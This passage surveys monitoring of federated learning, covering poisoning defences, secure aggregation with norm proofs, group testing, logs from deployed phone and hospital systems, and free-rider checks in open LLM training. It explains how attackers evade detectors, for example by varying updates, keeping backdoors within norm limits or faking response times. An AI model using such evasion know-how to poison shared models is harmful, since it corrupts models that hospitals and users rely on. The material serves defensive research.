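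Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, trained a model on hospital records from ten simulated hospitals to predict deaths in hospital. FoolsGold stopped fake hospitals that sent similar updates, but the test confirmed that attackers can evade it by varying their updates. The median and other robust rules withstood a minority of fake hospitals, but all failed when fakes made up half the group and trained on real records with reversed outcomes.

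Checking identities worked better. Tertulino and colleagues had a trusted authority issue digital credentials to hospitals, and the system rejected every update sent without one. The model performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60% of the would-be participants were fake. Credentials alone did not stop attacks by real hospitals that reversed their own labels, but credentials combined with a median did. This protection depends on an honest issuer and suits licensed hospitals better than anonymous phones.

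### What round duration can show

The rule for closing a round determines what the round's duration can reveal. If the coordinator selects 130 clients and closes the round when 100 have reported, the round stays open only while at least 31 clients are late or absent.

| Closing rule | What sets the duration | Effect of one stalled client |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for every client | The slowest client | The round never closes |
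| Fixed deadline | The operator's setting | One fewer update, same duration |
| Close after 100 of 130 reports | The 100th client to report | Little or none |

Smaller groups of stalled clients can still lengthen the round. If the 130 clients normally finish one second apart, a round that needs 100 reports takes 100 seconds. It takes about 108 seconds if 10 random clients stall, and about 130 if 30 do. If 31 stall, only 99 clients can report, so the round runs until a time limit ends it.

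A round is very unlikely to fail by chance. If each of the 130 clients independently has an 8% chance of going missing, about 10 will be absent in a typical round, and 31 absences would be nearly seven standard deviations above that. A failed round therefore suggests either a shared cause, such as a network fault or a bad software update, or a large group of clients stalling deliberately. About 22 such clients would be enough on average, because roughly nine of the others would be absent anyway.

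Closing early also gives fast clients more influence. If 13 of the 130 clients are hostile and reply immediately without training, they supply 13% of the 100 accepted updates instead of 10%. With equal weights and a clipping limit of $C$, they can move the average by up to $0.13C$ rather than $0.10C$, and the round takes no longer than usual.

A deadline tends to exclude slow clients, and Stricker and colleagues note that some organisations take longer to train because they have more data. A strict deadline could therefore repeatedly exclude the largest contributor, as in their dropout tests, even though every round finished on time.

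### Deliberate delay and stale updates

If the coordinator discards late updates, delaying an update past the deadline has the same effect on the model as blocking it. The blocking experiments by Severi and colleagues therefore reasonably indicate what targeted delay could do. With a fixed deadline, their attack on the text classifier would not have changed the round duration.

Other systems accept late updates, which can be stale, meaning the client trained on an old version of the model. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 0 and the shared model has it at 10. A client trains on that model and returns a change of −5. If other clients have already moved the parameter to 2, applying the full change takes it to −3, which is further from the best value. The coordinator can reduce the harm by giving older updates less weight.

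A stale update can also set off a norm alarm. If typical norms have fallen since a client received the model, its honest update will look unusually large. The closest experimental evidence is the random-selection test by Lin and colleagues, in which free riders stood out because they copied changes that spanned several rounds. That test used fake updates, so it does not show how much damage stale updates do, whether they come from honest clients or from attackers who deliberately held them back.

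None of these experiments tests whether round duration can reveal poisoning, and there is little reason to expect that it can. Training on false labels takes as long as training on correct ones, and multiplying a finished update by 100 adds almost no time.

The response times of individual clients could expose a careless free rider. If a hospital that normally needs 20 minutes to train replies after three seconds, it probably did not train. But a free rider can wait 20 minutes before replying, so a normal response time is not evidence that a client trained.

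## Tests of monitoring when individual updates are encrypted

A coordinator can time a client's reply even when the update is encrypted. But most of the detectors tested so far need to read individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

### A three-client example

Suppose clients A, B and C want to contribute the numbers 3, 5 and 40. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 148 becomes 48. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds and the other subtracts:

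| Client | Update | Masks | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +62 (shared with B), +17 (shared with C) | 82 |
| B | 5 | −62 (shared with A), +88 (shared with C) | 31 |
| C | 40 | −17 (shared with A), −88 (shared with B) | 35 |

The messages add up to 148, which wraps to 48, the sum of the three updates. The coordinator cannot tell that the update of 40 came from C, because clients A, B and C would have sent the same three messages for updates of 40, 5 and 3 if their masks had been 10, 32 and 36. Real clients mask every entry of an update in this way.

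If C disconnects before sending its message, the other two messages add up to 13 instead of 8, because the masks shared with C don't cancel. Clients therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining clients can help the coordinator remove the leftover masks.

The coordinator still sees the sum, which clients reported, and when, so it can track delivery rates and round durations as before. The norm of the sum is also a crude test for unusually large updates. If 100 honest updates of norm 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a norm of about 10. An attacker's update of norm 100 raises this to about 100, which is obvious but doesn't identify the sender, while one of norm 5 raises it only to about 11.

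### Relying on clients' own reports

Clients can clip their own updates and send the single bit that percentile tracking needs, but the coordinator cannot check that they did either honestly.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) suggest that clients report their norms and that the server set the limit at 1.5 times the median reported norm. False reports have little effect unless about half the clients lie, and the researchers think that reporting a norm reveals little private information. In their tests, the limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for handwritten digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for small photographs.

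An attacker can still report a norm of 0.5 and send an update of norm 50. The median keeps the limit sensible, but the coordinator needs another way to enforce it.

### Proving that a norm is within the limit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The client first commits to its update by sending an encoded version that hides the numbers but prevents the client from changing them later.

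Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, use a proof based on a fact about whole numbers. Every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares, and no negative number is. A client whose update $x$ has a norm of at most $B$ can therefore always find whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ whose squares fill the gap between the two squared lengths:

$$a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 = B^2 - \|x\|^2 .$$

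Suppose the limit is 6 and the update, after rounding to whole numbers, is (3, 4).

1. The client calculates the gap, 36 − 25 = 11, and writes it as $3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$.
2. It commits to the update and the four extra numbers, which together are (3, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0).
3. It proves that the squares of the committed numbers add up to 36. The coordinator doesn't learn how much of the 36 comes from the update.
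4. It proves that each committed number is small.
5. It proves that its encrypted upload contains the update it committed to. Otherwise it could prove something about one update and send another.

Step 4 is necessary because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Suppose the prime is 1,009 and an attacker's update is (6, 8), with norm 10. The gap is 36 − 100 = −64, which wraps to 945, and 945 is $30^2 + 6^2 + 3^2 + 0^2$. The six squares then add up to 1,045, which wraps to 36 and passes step 3. With these settings, step 4 allows no number above 9, so it rejects the 30. Six numbers of at most 9 have squares that total at most 486, too little to wrap around.

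Other systems differ mainly in what they can check and how they handle cheaters. In RoFL, clients commit to the square of every entry in their update and prove that the sum of the squares is within the limit. If a client's masks are inconsistent, the server has to abandon the round and try again with other clients, so a persistent cheater could delay training. *EIFFeL* (2021) supports any check on an update, not only a norm limit, and removes updates that fail. ACORN has two versions. One stops when it detects a cheater, and the other, ACORN-robust, uses further messages to identify and remove the cheater.

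Armadillo also removes cheaters. Each client encrypts its update with its own key and splits the key among a committee of 512 clients. The coordinator adds up the encrypted updates that came with valid proofs, and the committee reveals only the sum of the matching keys. Armadillo's privacy guarantee assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol. Ma and colleagues note that RoFL and ACORN claimed privacy against a dishonest coordinator but gave no formal proof that covers their norm checks.

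### What a valid proof leaves unknown

Honest clients clip their updates before generating proofs, so their proofs should almost never fail. A failed proof is therefore strong evidence of tampering or a software fault.

The coordinator learns much less from a valid proof. With a limit of 1, updates of norm 0.2 and 0.99 produce the same result, so the coordinator can't calculate a median norm or notice that a hospital's norms have gradually risen. It could ask for proofs against several limits to learn roughly where each norm lies, but every extra proof would take time and reveal more about the client.

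In Lycklama and colleagues' attack tests, some backdoors succeeded even though every hostile update stayed within the enforced norm limit and would have passed a norm proof. One client in each round was hostile, and the limit was 1.5 times the median norm. Backdoors aimed at common images, such as ordinary sevens, worked less than 10% of the time throughout training. A backdoor aimed at European-style sevens, which are rare in the data, worked half the time after 75 rounds. Another, which made the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, took 500 rounds to reach the same rate. Honest clients rarely have such images, so their updates do little to correct the error.

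### Testing overlapping groups

The server can also run secure aggregation separately in small groups of clients and test each group's combined model. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts this from medical group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples from several people and clears everyone in a pool that tests negative. The client groups overlap, so the server can use the pattern of failed tests to identify suspect clients.

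Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó (2025), in *Detect & Score*, illustrate the method with five clients in three groups. Suppose the clients are hospitals A to E, and the coordinator checks each group's model on test data of its own. If one hospital is hostile and the tests make no mistakes, the results are:

| Hostile hospital | Group 1 (A, C, D) | Group 2 (B, D, E) | Group 3 (A, D, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
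| A | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| B | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| C | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| D | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| E | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Each row is different, so three tests are enough to find a single attacker among five hospitals. Suppose group 1 passes and the other two fail. The pass clears A, C and D. Group 3 contains only A, D and E, so E must be hostile. E also explains why group 2 failed, but no test clears B, which could be a second attacker.

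The method stops working when there are too many attackers. With two hostile hospitals, all three groups fail their tests for seven of the ten possible pairs, and FedGT then flags every hospital. Real tests also sometimes give wrong results, so FedGT uses methods developed for correcting errors in transmitted data to interpret them.

The overlaps also reveal information about individuals. If the coordinator subtracts group 3's sum from group 1's, A and D cancel, leaving C's update minus E's. FedGT proves that the clients have the same privacy as in secure aggregation among m clients, where m is the smallest number of clients left after adding and subtracting the group sums in any way. Here m is two. FedGT's example uses only two groups, (A, B, D) and (B, C, E), which raises m to three, but the coordinator can no longer distinguish A from D.

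Later sums can also reveal an individual update. If the coordinator excluded B and then collected the sum of the same updates from A, C, D and E, it could subtract group 1's sum to get E's update exactly.

### Detecting attackers and scoring contributions together

*Detect & Score* combines FedGT's groups with Quality Inference, an earlier scoring method by Pejó and Biczók. The coordinator uses a different preset grouping in each round and compares how much each group improves the model, both within a round and between neighbouring rounds. Clients in the better group gain a point, and those in the worse group lose one. Clients also lose a point if their group fails to improve the model. Over many rounds, a client that worsens its groups' results gets a low total, and a clustering algorithm uses the totals to separate suspect clients from the rest.

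The tests used 15 clients, 20 rounds and attackers who shifted every label by one class. These are the average F1 scores over ten runs with five attackers:

| Data | Combined scoring, every round | FedGT, every round | FedGT, best single round | Comparing individual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, unevenly spread | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
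| Skin-lesion images | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Catching four of the five attackers and wrongly flagging one honest client would give an F1 score of 0.80. Flagging all 15 clients would give 0.50, and FedGT did no better than that on photographs spread unevenly across clients, even when it tested every round. The combined method did much better on these photographs, although its score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.22). The comparison method in the last column measured how closely each client's update matched the overall average, which requires access to individual updates. The experiments did not include a federation without attackers, where Mármol Campos and colleagues' clustering detector wrongly excluded about a fifth of clients.

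The researchers tested the contribution scores by mislabelling a different share of each client's data, from about 6% for the first client to 94% for the last. They compared the order of the scores with the order of the mislabelling, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The combined method reached 0.94 on evenly spread photographs, 0.79 on unevenly spread ones and 0.68 on skin lesions. Leave-one-out scores, which need individual updates, reached 1.00, 0.61 and 0.58. The test shows that the method can recognise bad labels, but not whether it would give a fair score to a hospital with rare and valuable scans.

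Within a round, no combination of the group sums isolates one client's model. This protection may weaken late in training, when a client's model hardly changes between rounds. If the coordinator gets the sum for A, B and C in one round and the sum for A and B in the next, subtracting the second from the first gives approximately C's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave the design of groups that prevent this to future work. The score also reveals something about the client, since a low score suggests that a hospital's labels are poor.

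In a longer version of the paper, Xhemrishi and colleagues say they ran the simulations without encryption, so they reported accuracy but did not measure overhead. They also tried spreading FedGT's groups over successive rounds, as training on phones would require, but got no meaningful results.

### Splitting the check between two servers

If two organisations run separate servers and don't share the parts they receive, a client can split its update into two random-looking parts and send one to each. *DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for industrial devices. Each server subtracts the average of the parts it holds from each part. The first server then sends its results to the second, which adds together the two results for each client. The randomness cancels, leaving each client's update minus the average of all updates. The second server compares the directions of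 these differences, looks for unusual patterns and gives suspicious clients less weight.

One test used 50 clients, 20 of them hostile, with CIFAR-10 images distributed unevenly among the clients. Under an attack that pushes against the average of the honest updates, the model reached 64.5% accuracy. ShieldFL, which compares encrypted updates, reached 59.2%, and plain averaging reached 10%, which is no better than guessing.

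However, the second server can work out every update. With the updates 3, 5 and 40 from the masking example, it holds the differences −13, −11 and 24. If all clients have equal weight, the published average is 16, and adding 16 to each difference gives the original updates. With unequal weights, the server can still calculate the average because the weights are public. Han and colleagues present a theorem that neither server learns anything about individual updates. In their proof, they replace the first server's messages with random values, but they don't account for the masks cancelling when the second server adds its own parts. The accuracy results therefore describe a detector that can, in effect, read every update.

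A better protocol might fix this, but it would still need two servers that don't collude. Lycklama and colleagues learned from companies working on federated learning that organisations have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

### Costs, dropouts and privacy compared

The figures below come from different machines and model sizes, so they show only rough differences in cost.

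| Method | Computation | Upload per client | Dropouts and cheaters | What it reveals about a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit reports | Negligible | One extra masked bit | Tolerates dropouts; can't identify liars | Nothing beyond the totals |
| RoFL | 157 s per client for 262,000 parameters | 75 MB | Tolerates dropouts; a cheater can force a restart | Whether its norm is within the limit |
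| EIFFeL | 2.4 s per round with 100 clients on handwritten digits | Grows with the square of the number of clients | Removes cheaters | Whether its update passes the check |
| ACORN-robust | About 9 s per client for 16,000 parameters (estimate) | Not measured | Removes cheaters, usually within 9 to 13 exchanges | Whether its norm is within the limit |
| Armadillo | About 15 s per client for 16,000 parameters | 0.66 MB | Removes cheaters in 3 exchanges | Whether its norm is within the limit |
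| *Detect & Score* | Not measured | One masked update per group | Not tested | Group sums and a quality score |
| DP2Guard | Close to plain averaging | Twice an ordinary update | Not tested | The whole update, to the second server |

Ma and colleagues estimated ACORN-robust's computing time by counting its operations, because its designers had not implemented it. *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for comparing secure aggregation protocols, includes a version of ACORN without the norm proofs, so it can't measure the overhead they add.

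An exchange in the table is one set of messages between the coordinator and the clients. Some clients respond too late in every exchange, so a protocol with more exchanges loses more clients. If a protocol can tolerate 10% dropouts in total, it can lose about 3.3% of clients per exchange over three exchanges, but only about 1.1% over nine. Ma and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients with a 12-second wait per exchange. A protocol with three exchanges finished, but one with nine failed because it needed a longer wait per exchange.

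Model size is a bigger obstacle for norm proofs. RoFL uploads about 286 bytes per parameter and Armadillo about 41, compared with 4 for an ordinary update. RoFL's computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A client training Google's smallest keyboard model, which has 2.4 million parameters, would need about 24 minutes on the fast test machine and upload nearly 700 MB in every round. A weaker machine took about three times as long in the tests. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and consider large language models out of scope.

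Lycklama and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the overhead. One trains the model through a smaller set of numbers. For an image model with 273,000 parameters, this cut the time per round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. Secure aggregation alone took 21 seconds per round.

The other limits the size of each entry instead of the norm and checks only a random sample of entries, which the server chooses after clients have committed to their updates. If 0.5% of the entries are too large, checking about 3,700 leaves a 1 in 100 million chance of missing them all, however large the model is. For 262,000 parameters, this cut the client's proof time from 154 seconds to 9. The protection is weaker, though. If each entry can be as large as 0.01, an update with 262,000 entries can still have a norm of 5.1. An attacker who exceeds the limit in only a few entries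 will also probably escape the check.

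## Operating records from deployed federated systems

Operators of deployed federated systems have to work out from their logs how many clients are slow, offline or hostile, whereas researchers running simulations set these numbers themselves. Bonawitz and colleagues published the fullest early account of such logs in 2019, after Google had run its federated learning system on phones for more than a year.

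### A day in Google's phone system

The system drew on about 10 million phones a day, and up to 10,000 took part at the same time. A typical round used a few hundred. On average, 6% to 10% of the phones in a round dropped out because of computing errors, network failures or a change in the phone's state, such as its owner picking it up. To compensate, the server usually selected 30% more phones than it needed and ignored the slowest.

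One keyboard model for next-word prediction trained for 3,000 rounds in five days, or two to three minutes per round. It learned from 1.5 million users, which is 500 per round if nobody took part twice. Rounds were typically about that size, so most phones probably took part only once, which would have left almost no data for testing each phone's delivery rate.

Participation also varied with the time of day. Among mostly American phones, four times as many took part at the busiest time as at the quietest, because phones are more often idle and charging at night. Dropouts were more common during the day. The server waited for enough phones before starting a round, so the number of completed rounds rose and fell with participation. Daly and colleagues noted in 2024 that servers in large phone systems still had limited control over which phones take part, since each phone trains only when local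 conditions allow.

A fixed alarm threshold works badly when participation swings this much. If 10,000 phones take part at night and 2,500 in the afternoon, an alarm that sounds below 3,000 would go off every afternoon, yet 70% of the phones could drop out at night without triggering it. Comparing each hour's count with the count at the same hour on previous days avoids both problems.

### Why lateness is ordinary

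Google's phones logged every step of a training session: checking in, downloading the task, starting and finishing training, and uploading the result. The engineers turned each session into a short string of symbols and counted how often each string occurred. For one group of phones, Bonawitz and colleagues list three outcomes:

| How the session ended | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| The server accepted the update | 75% |
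| The phone finished training, but the server had stopped accepting updates | 22% |
| Something interrupted the phone during training | 2% |

The published counts are exactly 75%, 22% and 2% of 1,488,535, so the engineers probably calculated them from rounded percentages. The shares are therefore accurate only to about one percentage point.

Most of the lateness comes from the server's own settings. If it selects 130 phones and stops after 100 updates, 30 phones must either drop out or finish too late:

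$$\text{late} = \text{selected} - \text{needed} - \text{dropped out}.$$

With three dropouts, 27 phones are late, or 21% of those selected, which is close to Google's 22%. More dropouts mean fewer late phones:

| Dropouts among 130 phones | Accepted updates | Late phones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 5 |
| 35 | 95 | 0 |

A sudden fall in the number of late phones gives early warning that fewer spare phones are left, whereas the number of accepted updates stays at 100 until more than 30 phones drop out.

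Lateness is weak evidence that a particular phone is hostile. Suppose 0.1% of phones are hostile, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Out of 100,000 sessions, about 22,000 would end late and 100 would involve a hostile phone. Even if every hostile phone were late, fewer than 1 in 200 flagged late sessions would involve one. Flagging them would also be useless against poisoning, because the server has already rejected the late updates. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that attackers can deliberately cause delays and dropouts, and recommend tracking dropout patterns over time. That is feasible for named hospitals but not for anonymous phones that rarely return.

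Records from Meta suggest that excluding slow phones does real harm. Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Papaya*, trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Up to 10% of clients dropped out, much as at Google. Training times differed by a factor of more than 100, and the slowest phones often had the most data. The team compared three ways of handling them, each after one million client updates. Lower perplexity means better predictions:

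| Method | Perplexity, all clients | Perplexity, clients with the most data | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every selected phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
| Select 30% extra and discard the slowest | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 |
| Train without rounds | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 |

Discarding the slowest phones made training seven times as fast but raised perplexity by 53% for the clients with the most data. A rule that flagged slow phones as anomalous would exclude many of the same clients.

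Phones can also report days late without anything being wrong. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly Meta could collect statistics from nearly 100 million phones. Each phone sent only a short summary rather than training a model. The server had about 85% of the data after 16 hours, 90% after 24 hours and more than 96% after four days. Most of the delay in the first 16 hours came from the software, which spreads reports randomly over that period to avoid overloading the server. Later data came from phones that people used or connected less often. Connection speed made little difference.

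### Training without rounds

Meta's preferred method in *Papaya* is asynchronous training, which has no rounds and so no round duration. Each phone uploads its update when it finishes, and another phone takes its place. The server changes the model each time it has collected a set number of updates, such as 100.

The nearest equivalent to round duration is the time between successive model versions. It depends on the whole group's speed and hardly at all on the slowest phone. If 1,300 phones are training and one stalls, the server loses less than 0.1% of its capacity. By contrast, when Meta's server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the average round took 21 times as long as the average phone's training.

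The server also tracks staleness, the number of times the model has changed since a phone downloaded it. An update with staleness $s$ gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s}}.$$

A phone that downloads version 50 of the model and uploads its update when the server has reached version 53 has a staleness of 3, so its update counts half as much as a fresh one. The server calculates staleness from its own records, so a phone cannot misreport it. A phone that stalls deliberately only reduces its own influence, and the server drops it once its staleness passes a set maximum. In Meta's tests, the phones also had a four-minute training limit.

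### Alerts and the faults they exposed

In the Google system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, phones reported when training ran, how long it took, how much memory it used and which errors occurred, along with the phone model and software version. The server recorded how many phones it accepted and rejected, how long each phase of a round lasted and how much data it sent and received. Automatic monitors followed these figures over time and alerted engineers to large deviations. The paper doesn't give the thresholds or the false alarm rate.

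Monitoring exposed two faults. Phones were training when they shouldn't have been, and dropout rates were much higher than the engineers expected. The session log also helped engineers narrow down the cause of a problem. Failures during upload, after training has finished, probably come from the network, while failures as soon as training starts more likely come from the model.

Training can also fail on phones that run old software. About once every three months, Google's team encountered a change in its machine-learning software that would have stopped a training task from working on some phones, but that the team could fix by converting the task automatically. Slightly fewer changes needed complicated workarounds. Operators can find such faults more easily if they break down the figures by software version. Suppose 5% of phones run a version on which training always fails, and 8% of the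 others drop out as usual. The overall dropout rate rises only from 8% to about 13%, but the rate on the faulty version is 100%.

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes an Apple server that records average running times, errors and the amount of data available on phones. The server closes a task after a set time or once it has enough results, and ignores any that arrive later. Before storing anything, it removes user and device identifiers, including IP addresses. Apple would therefore see if errors doubled across its phones, but it can't tell whether the same phone sent unusual results twice. Owners can look up what their own phones sent.

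A later Apple paper shows how little companies publish about operations. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to decide which app should handle a request to Apple's assistant, such as playing music. In a two-week test on about 15 million devices, the share of completed tasks rose by 0.07% and the assistant asked users to choose between apps 15.6% less often. The paper gives no dropout rate or round duration. It also omits the number of devices that had usable data, leaving the placeholder "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" in the text.

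### Hospitals

Hospitals provide fewer operating records because few have used federated learning outside research. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 612 studies in which only 5.2%, about 32, concerned clinical use in practice. FL-Net is due to go live at ten hospitals in nine countries. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) mentions a German network that has reached all 38 university clinics, with a detailed report of real training at six of them.

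Garcia-Dias and colleagues connected one site in the UK with one in Thailand and trained a model on synthetic chest X-rays. Their most useful record for monitoring is of a fault in one of the platform's example programs, whose image preparation code fed the model X-rays turned on their sides. Every performance measure fell, but the software raised no error.

An alert for sudden changes would miss a fault like this if the fault were present from the first round, because the poor results would become the baseline. Comparing sites wouldn't reveal it either if they all ran the same program. The team now checks each program's prepared images against the original scans whenever someone changes the code. Since version 0.10.0, released on 29 September 2026, it also runs every example program before each release.

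Hospital networks can also make timing and connection records misleading. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes training between Heidelberg and Utrecht on scans of children who needed radiotherapy. Firewalls blocked a direct connection, so Heidelberg uploaded its model to a cloud storage service, and a stand-in client in Utrecht fetched the file and passed it to the server. The stand-in could therefore appear connected while Heidelberg was offline, and delays at the storage service could slow a round. The Heidelberg computer also had 16 processor cores against Utrecht's 96, so training times could differ a good deal even when both sites were working normally.

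*Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) describes a hospital deployment in which a policy engine blocks violations of agreed rules before anything crosses the network and records them in an audit log. This log is good evidence of unauthorised actions, but it would not record a poisoned update from an authorised hospital, because such an update breaks no access rule.

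The same deployment sends only a small classifier between sites, while a large model that prepares the blood-test data stays fixed at each hospital. Sending both models would mean sending roughly 1,000 times as many parameters per round. The small update also makes the cryptographic norm proofs from the previous section more practical. The hospitals tested patients for different clinical reasons, so lasting differences between their updates would be normal.

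### Privacy budgets in practice

Meta's analytics system limits the privacy loss of each query but does not keep a strict total across queries. In tests, Srinivas and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 1 at $\delta = 10^{-8}$ for each release of results. If the same data entered 20 such releases, adding the losses would give an upper bound of 20 on the total $\varepsilon$. The researchers try to stop analysts from repeatedly querying the same data, and leave stronger limits and more sophisticated accounting to future versions. Each phone also refuses any query whose privacy settings don't meet limits stored on the phone.

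Singapore's government technology agency gives operators a procedure instead of a number. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* sets no fixed $\varepsilon$ because stronger privacy usually means more noise and a less accurate model, and the right balance depends on how sensitive the data is and which attacks the operator expects. Each project should instead document:

- the noise multiplier and clipping limit, and how the team chose and tested them;
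- the expected privacy budget for the planned number of rounds, batch size, sampling rate and amount of data;
- the effect on the model's accuracy;
- the remaining risks, and who accepted them.

This is sensible because the same training run can have different values of $\varepsilon$ depending on the accountant and on whether the guarantee protects a record or a whole client. But it also lets an operator justify a very weak guarantee, so its usefulness depends on someone independent reading the justification.

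The expected privacy budget can also serve as an alarm. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* tells operators to stop training when they reach the planned number of rounds, the model stops improving or the privacy budget runs out. An operator who also records the total actually spent can run the spending alerts described earlier.

### What guidance and software record

GovTech Singapore wants pilot projects to log at least who took part, when each round started and ended, the configuration, whether secure aggregation and differential privacy were on, whether any clients dropped out, and where the operator stored copies of the model. Production systems should also monitor security events, model performance, operational health and cost. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends a similar record for every round and adds software versions,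 approval status and test results from each hospital.

NVIDIA FLARE, the software behind the Heidelberg and Utrecht training, has a component that writes a file of results after each round. According to NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.widgets.metrics_artifact_writer* (2026), the file contains the round number, each site's performance figures and, where available, its weight in the average. The table compares it with Google's 2019 logs and Singapore's minimum for pilots:

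| Signal | Google's phone system | Singapore's minimum log | NVIDIA's results file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update norm | Not listed | Not listed | Not included |
| Privacy budget | Not listed | Whether differential privacy was on | Not included |
| Participation | Numbers accepted and rejected | Names of participants, and whether any dropped out | Sites that reported performance figures |
| Contribution value | Not listed; average model performance only | Not listed | Not included; each site's performance figures only |
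| Round duration | Length of each phase | Start and end times | Not included |

All three are better suited to finding outages than poisoning. An operator worried about poisoning would also need each update's norm before clipping, the running privacy total, and tests of the model on each site's data.

NVIDIA's file can still help reveal anomalies. By default, a site's weight is the number of training steps it reports, so a hospital that suddenly reports 100 times as many would stand out. The component also skips infinite or undefined figures and records that it did so, which could reveal a site where training has broken down. Sites that report no performance figures don't appear, so the file isn't a complete record of which sites took part. The averages also rely on figures that clients report themselves, so a dishonest client can distort them.

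GovTech Singapore's guide recommends monitoring update statistics to catch malicious clients, but it also recommends secure aggregation, which hides each client's statistics from the coordinator. The guide acknowledges that secure aggregation doesn't stop poisoned updates, and it advises teams to test whether abnormal updates can distort a model before they release it. Operators who want both protections need norm proofs or group tests, which have the limits seen in the protocol experiments.

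### What missing attack reports can show

The incidents that Bonawitz and colleagues describe were faults, and the papers from Meta and Apple report no confirmed poisoning either. These papers mainly explain how the systems work, so their authors had little reason to list security incidents.

The systems' privacy protections would also make an attack hard to confirm afterwards. Google's server kept individual updates only in memory and stored nothing from a round until it had combined them. This protected users if someone broke into the data centre, but an engineer who later suspected a backdoor would have had no individual updates to examine. Apple's removal of identifiers creates a similar difficulty.

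A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose attackers have poisoned all of 40 deployed systems, operators notice a quarter of the attacks, and they publish a fifth of those they notice. Each attack then has a 5% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of the 40 does is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 13\%.$$

Finding no published cases would therefore not rule out the possibility that every system had been attacked. If operators noticed and published every attack, finding no cases would be strong evidence against a high attack rate, because a rate above about 7% would produce at least one case among 40 systems more than 95% of the time.

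The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against crude attacks than against backdoors. Google and Apple both test new models on live users, so they would probably notice an attack that ruined a model's accuracy, even if they mistook it for a fault. A backdoor could pass the same test. If its trigger occurs in one request in a million, it can change the share of completed tasks by at most 0.0001 percentage points, far less than the 0.07% improvement that Apple measured on 15 million devices.

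Bad behaviour alone would not prove poisoning. The sideways X-rays lowered every performance measure, as an attack on accuracy might. To confirm an attack, an operator would have to reproduce the behaviour, rule out faults in the data and software, and trace it to particular updates or accounts. Tracing it requires records of individual clients, which phone systems avoid keeping to protect their users.

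## Records from open language-model training runs

Some groups that train language models over the internet score every client by name or account number, whereas phone systems avoid keeping records of individual clients. Almost anyone with suitable hardware can join these runs, and some runs pay clients for their updates. Honest training requires expensive graphics processors, but a free rider can earn the same reward with very little work if the coordinator accepts a plausible update from it. The coordinator therefore has to judge updates to decide whom to pay, even if nobody tries to poison the model.

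The training closely resembles federated averaging. The main difference is that the training text is public, so the coordinator can choose which text each client uses, give every client a similar mix and test updates on the same kind of text. It also does not need to encrypt updates or keep a privacy budget.

### Quick checks on many clients

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a scoring system on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. They used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Coordinators called validators score the clients and put up their own tokens, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty work.

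Each round ends with a short submission window. Clients upload their updates to cloud storage, which records the upload time, and the validator ignores any update that arrives outside the window. The validator also checks that each update has the right dimensions and number format.

The next check tests whether the client has been training the current model. Every client sends two parameter values from each block of the model, $N$ values in all, and the validator compares them with its own:

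$$\text{sync score} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{client}}\right|.$$

Gauntlet uses only the sign of the combined update, so each parameter moves up or down by exactly the learning rate $\alpha$ in every round. A score of 1 means that the client's parameters differ from the validator's by an average of one step, and the limit is 3. With a learning rate of 0.001, an average gap of 0.004 gives a score of 4, so the client fails.

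The score can be lower than the number of rounds a client has missed, because steps in opposite directions cancel. A client would fail after missing four rounds if every parameter kept moving the same way, or about 15 if the directions were random. A free rider can also pass by keeping its copy of the model up to date without training it.

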